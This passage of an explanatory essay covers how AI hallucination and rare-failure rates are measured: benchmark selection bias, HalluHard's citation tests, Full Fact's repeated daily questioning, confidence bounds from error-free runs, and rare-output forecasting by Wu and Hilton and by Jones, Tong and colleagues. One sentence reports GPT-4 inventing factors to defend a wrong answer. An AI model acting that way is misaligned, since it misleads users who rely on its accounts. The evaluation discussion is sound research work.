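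This selection can greatly inflate the error rate. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, a rate of 1%. A test designer keeps only the 300 questions that another model got wrong, and the first model got 90 of those wrong too. Its error rate on the test is 30%, even though its answers haven't changed.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, went through this kind of filter. It contains only questions that at least one model had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The article reports that Oumi, a start-up working for the New York Times, entered the SimpleQA questions into Google and checked the AI-written summaries above the search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3.

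The Decoder concludes that at Google's scale this error rate still means millions of wrong answers every hour. That would follow only if people's searches were about as hard as the questions in SimpleQA. Google objected that they aren't, and that the test contains errors. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish the error rate for ordinary searches. Measuring that would require checking the answers to a random sample of real searches.

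A test made up of invented names would underestimate how often a model hallucinates about rare facts. HalluHard, a hallucination test, came with a smaller experiment of 350 short questions. The Decoder reports that models tended to abstain when a question was about something the researchers had made up, but hallucinated far more often about real things that are little known, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The researchers suggest that training text contains fragments about such things, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right.

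### False references and false content

HalluHard's main test has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The researchers check whether each cited source exists and whether it supports what the model attributes to it.

These are the error rates on research questions:

| Model | Source doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the content |
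|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed over four fifths of Opus's false references but only about two thirds of its false content. GPT-5.2 Thinking's links nearly always led to a real paper, but about half the time the paper didn't support the claim it was cited for. Counting only invented references would have put both models' error rates at about 7%.

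The length of an answer also affects such figures. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and the claims are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one falsehood. HalluHard found that models which reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, and so had more opportunities for error.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns except in programming, where they fell, perhaps because follow-up questions tended to be narrower than the first request. The researchers attribute the rise to the model building on its own earlier mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it invented factors to defend a wrong answer. Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn came up again later, so repetition is probably only part of the reason. A test that stops after one answer therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates over a whole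 conversation.

### Asking again on another day

Most benchmarks ask each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by noting that the index hardly changed when they ran the test ten times on a sample of models. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets question A right and question B wrong on one run, then does the reverse on the next, its score is the same both times.

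*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looked at the individual answers. Staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. The report also describes weaknesses that seem more systematic. Chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

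Repeating a test is a good way to find errors that occur inconsistently. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in twenty, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, while seventy daily tests have a 97% chance. If the error occurs one time in a thousand, seventy tests have only a 7% chance of catching it.

However, a change from one day to the next may be due to a model update or different web search results rather than random sampling. Repeating questions also doesn't make up for having too few of them. Suppose 5% of the questions people ask always get a false answer. A random set of 22 questions has a 32% chance of including none of these, whether the tester asks each question once or every day for a year.

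### What a clean test can show

Now suppose a developer claims that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 answers. Testers ask n questions and find no error. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate that would make a clean run very unlikely is hard to reconcile with the result. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

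(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 answers without an error. For 1 in a million, they need three million. If one error turns up in n answers, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so testers need about 47,000 answers in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

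The 95% confidence level describes the method, not this particular system. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would find no errors. The probability that the rate is lower than 1 in 10,000 isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one believed before the test.

Current benchmarks are far too small to measure rare errors. If a model answered all 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 without an error, we could conclude only that its error rate on such questions is below about 1 in 1,000. For HalluHard's 950 opening questions, the limit would be about 1 in 300. Measuring a rare error rate takes more answers than setting an upper limit on it. The uncertainty is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of errors found, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs a hundred errors. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, finding that many would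 take about a million answers.

Mistakes in the answer key can make a measured error rate as unreliable as a small sample does. The Decoder reports that around 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty. At that rate, a perfect model would be marked wrong about 300 times in 10,000, making it hard to detect real errors that occur once in 10,000 answers. People could recheck all the answers marked wrong if there are only a few hundred, but errors that the grader marks correct are much harder to find. If the grader misses one error in five, 30,000 answers with no detected errors support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1 in 8,000.

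The test questions must also be distinct and come from the same source as those in real use. Asking "What is the capital of France?" thirty thousand times bounds the error rate only for that question.

### Probabilities too small to sample

A tester who can see a model's probabilities doesn't always have to sample until a rare output occurs. For one prompt and one exact text, the tester can compute the probability with the chain rule, even if it is one in a trillion. Estimating the probability across different prompts is harder, because the unwanted output may be practically impossible after most prompts and likely after a few.

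*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how likely a randomly drawn prompt is to make a model output a particular token. The models always chose the most likely token, so the only randomness was in the prompt.

One group of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different source in which the rare output is common and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the usual probability of prompt x and Q(x) its probability under the new source, each prompt that produces the output counts as

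P(x) ÷ Q(x)

and each other prompt counts as zero. The average over all the prompts drawn is the estimate.

Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which independently appears in one prompt in a thousand. Failures then occur once in a million prompts. A tester draws prompts in which each word independently appears half the time, so a quarter of them fail. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or four in a million, to correct for how much more often the word pair appears in the test. Averaging over all the prompts drawn, with successes counted as zero, gives the true rate of one in a million. A few hundred prompts are enough for a close estimate.

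The tester in this example already knew which words caused the failure. Wu and Hilton's methods have to search for prompts that cause it, using the model's internal calculations as a guide. If the search misses one kind of these prompts, the estimate will be too low, and the result will contain no sign of the error.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require any observed failures. It records the model's internal values or logits on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the rare token. Suppose the gap between the token's logit and the highest one is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The token would then reach the highest logit about three times in ten million. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the estimate is almost ten times as high, so even a small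 error in the fit can make it very inaccurate.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on tokens with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the true probabilities from around four billion random prompts and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would find no example about half the time even for the most common of these tokens. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. However, the models had at most four layers, far fewer than a chatbot, and the target was always a single token. Wu and Hilton say that guarantees about worst-case behaviour will require new methods.

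Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and behaviours that matter in practice, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour in one sampled answer. They then forecast the largest such probability among many more queries than they have tested.

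The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Each query gets a score

s = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. For many distributions, the share of queries with a score above s falls roughly exponentially once s is high enough:

ln(share above s) ≈ b − a × s

The constants a and b come from a straight line fitted to the highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the top score should be near the point where the share is 1 ÷ n, so

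highest score ≈ (b + ln n) ÷ a

This means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the largest probability is typically 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Three more tenfold increases, to a million queries, bring it down to 2.9, so the worst of those queries should produce the behaviour about 5% of the time. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing.

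The forecast depends on the fitted line. If the figure for 100 queries had been 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million would be almost 10%. Jones and colleagues nevertheless report that they predicted several kinds of unwanted behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

The method assumes that the later queries resemble the earlier ones. If users start asking about a subject that the test left out, or look for prompts that make the model fail, the line fitted to the old queries no longer applies. Jones and colleagues studied harmful behaviours, not factual errors. To use their method for false statements, a tester would have to know which of the model's possible answers to each of the thousand queries are false.
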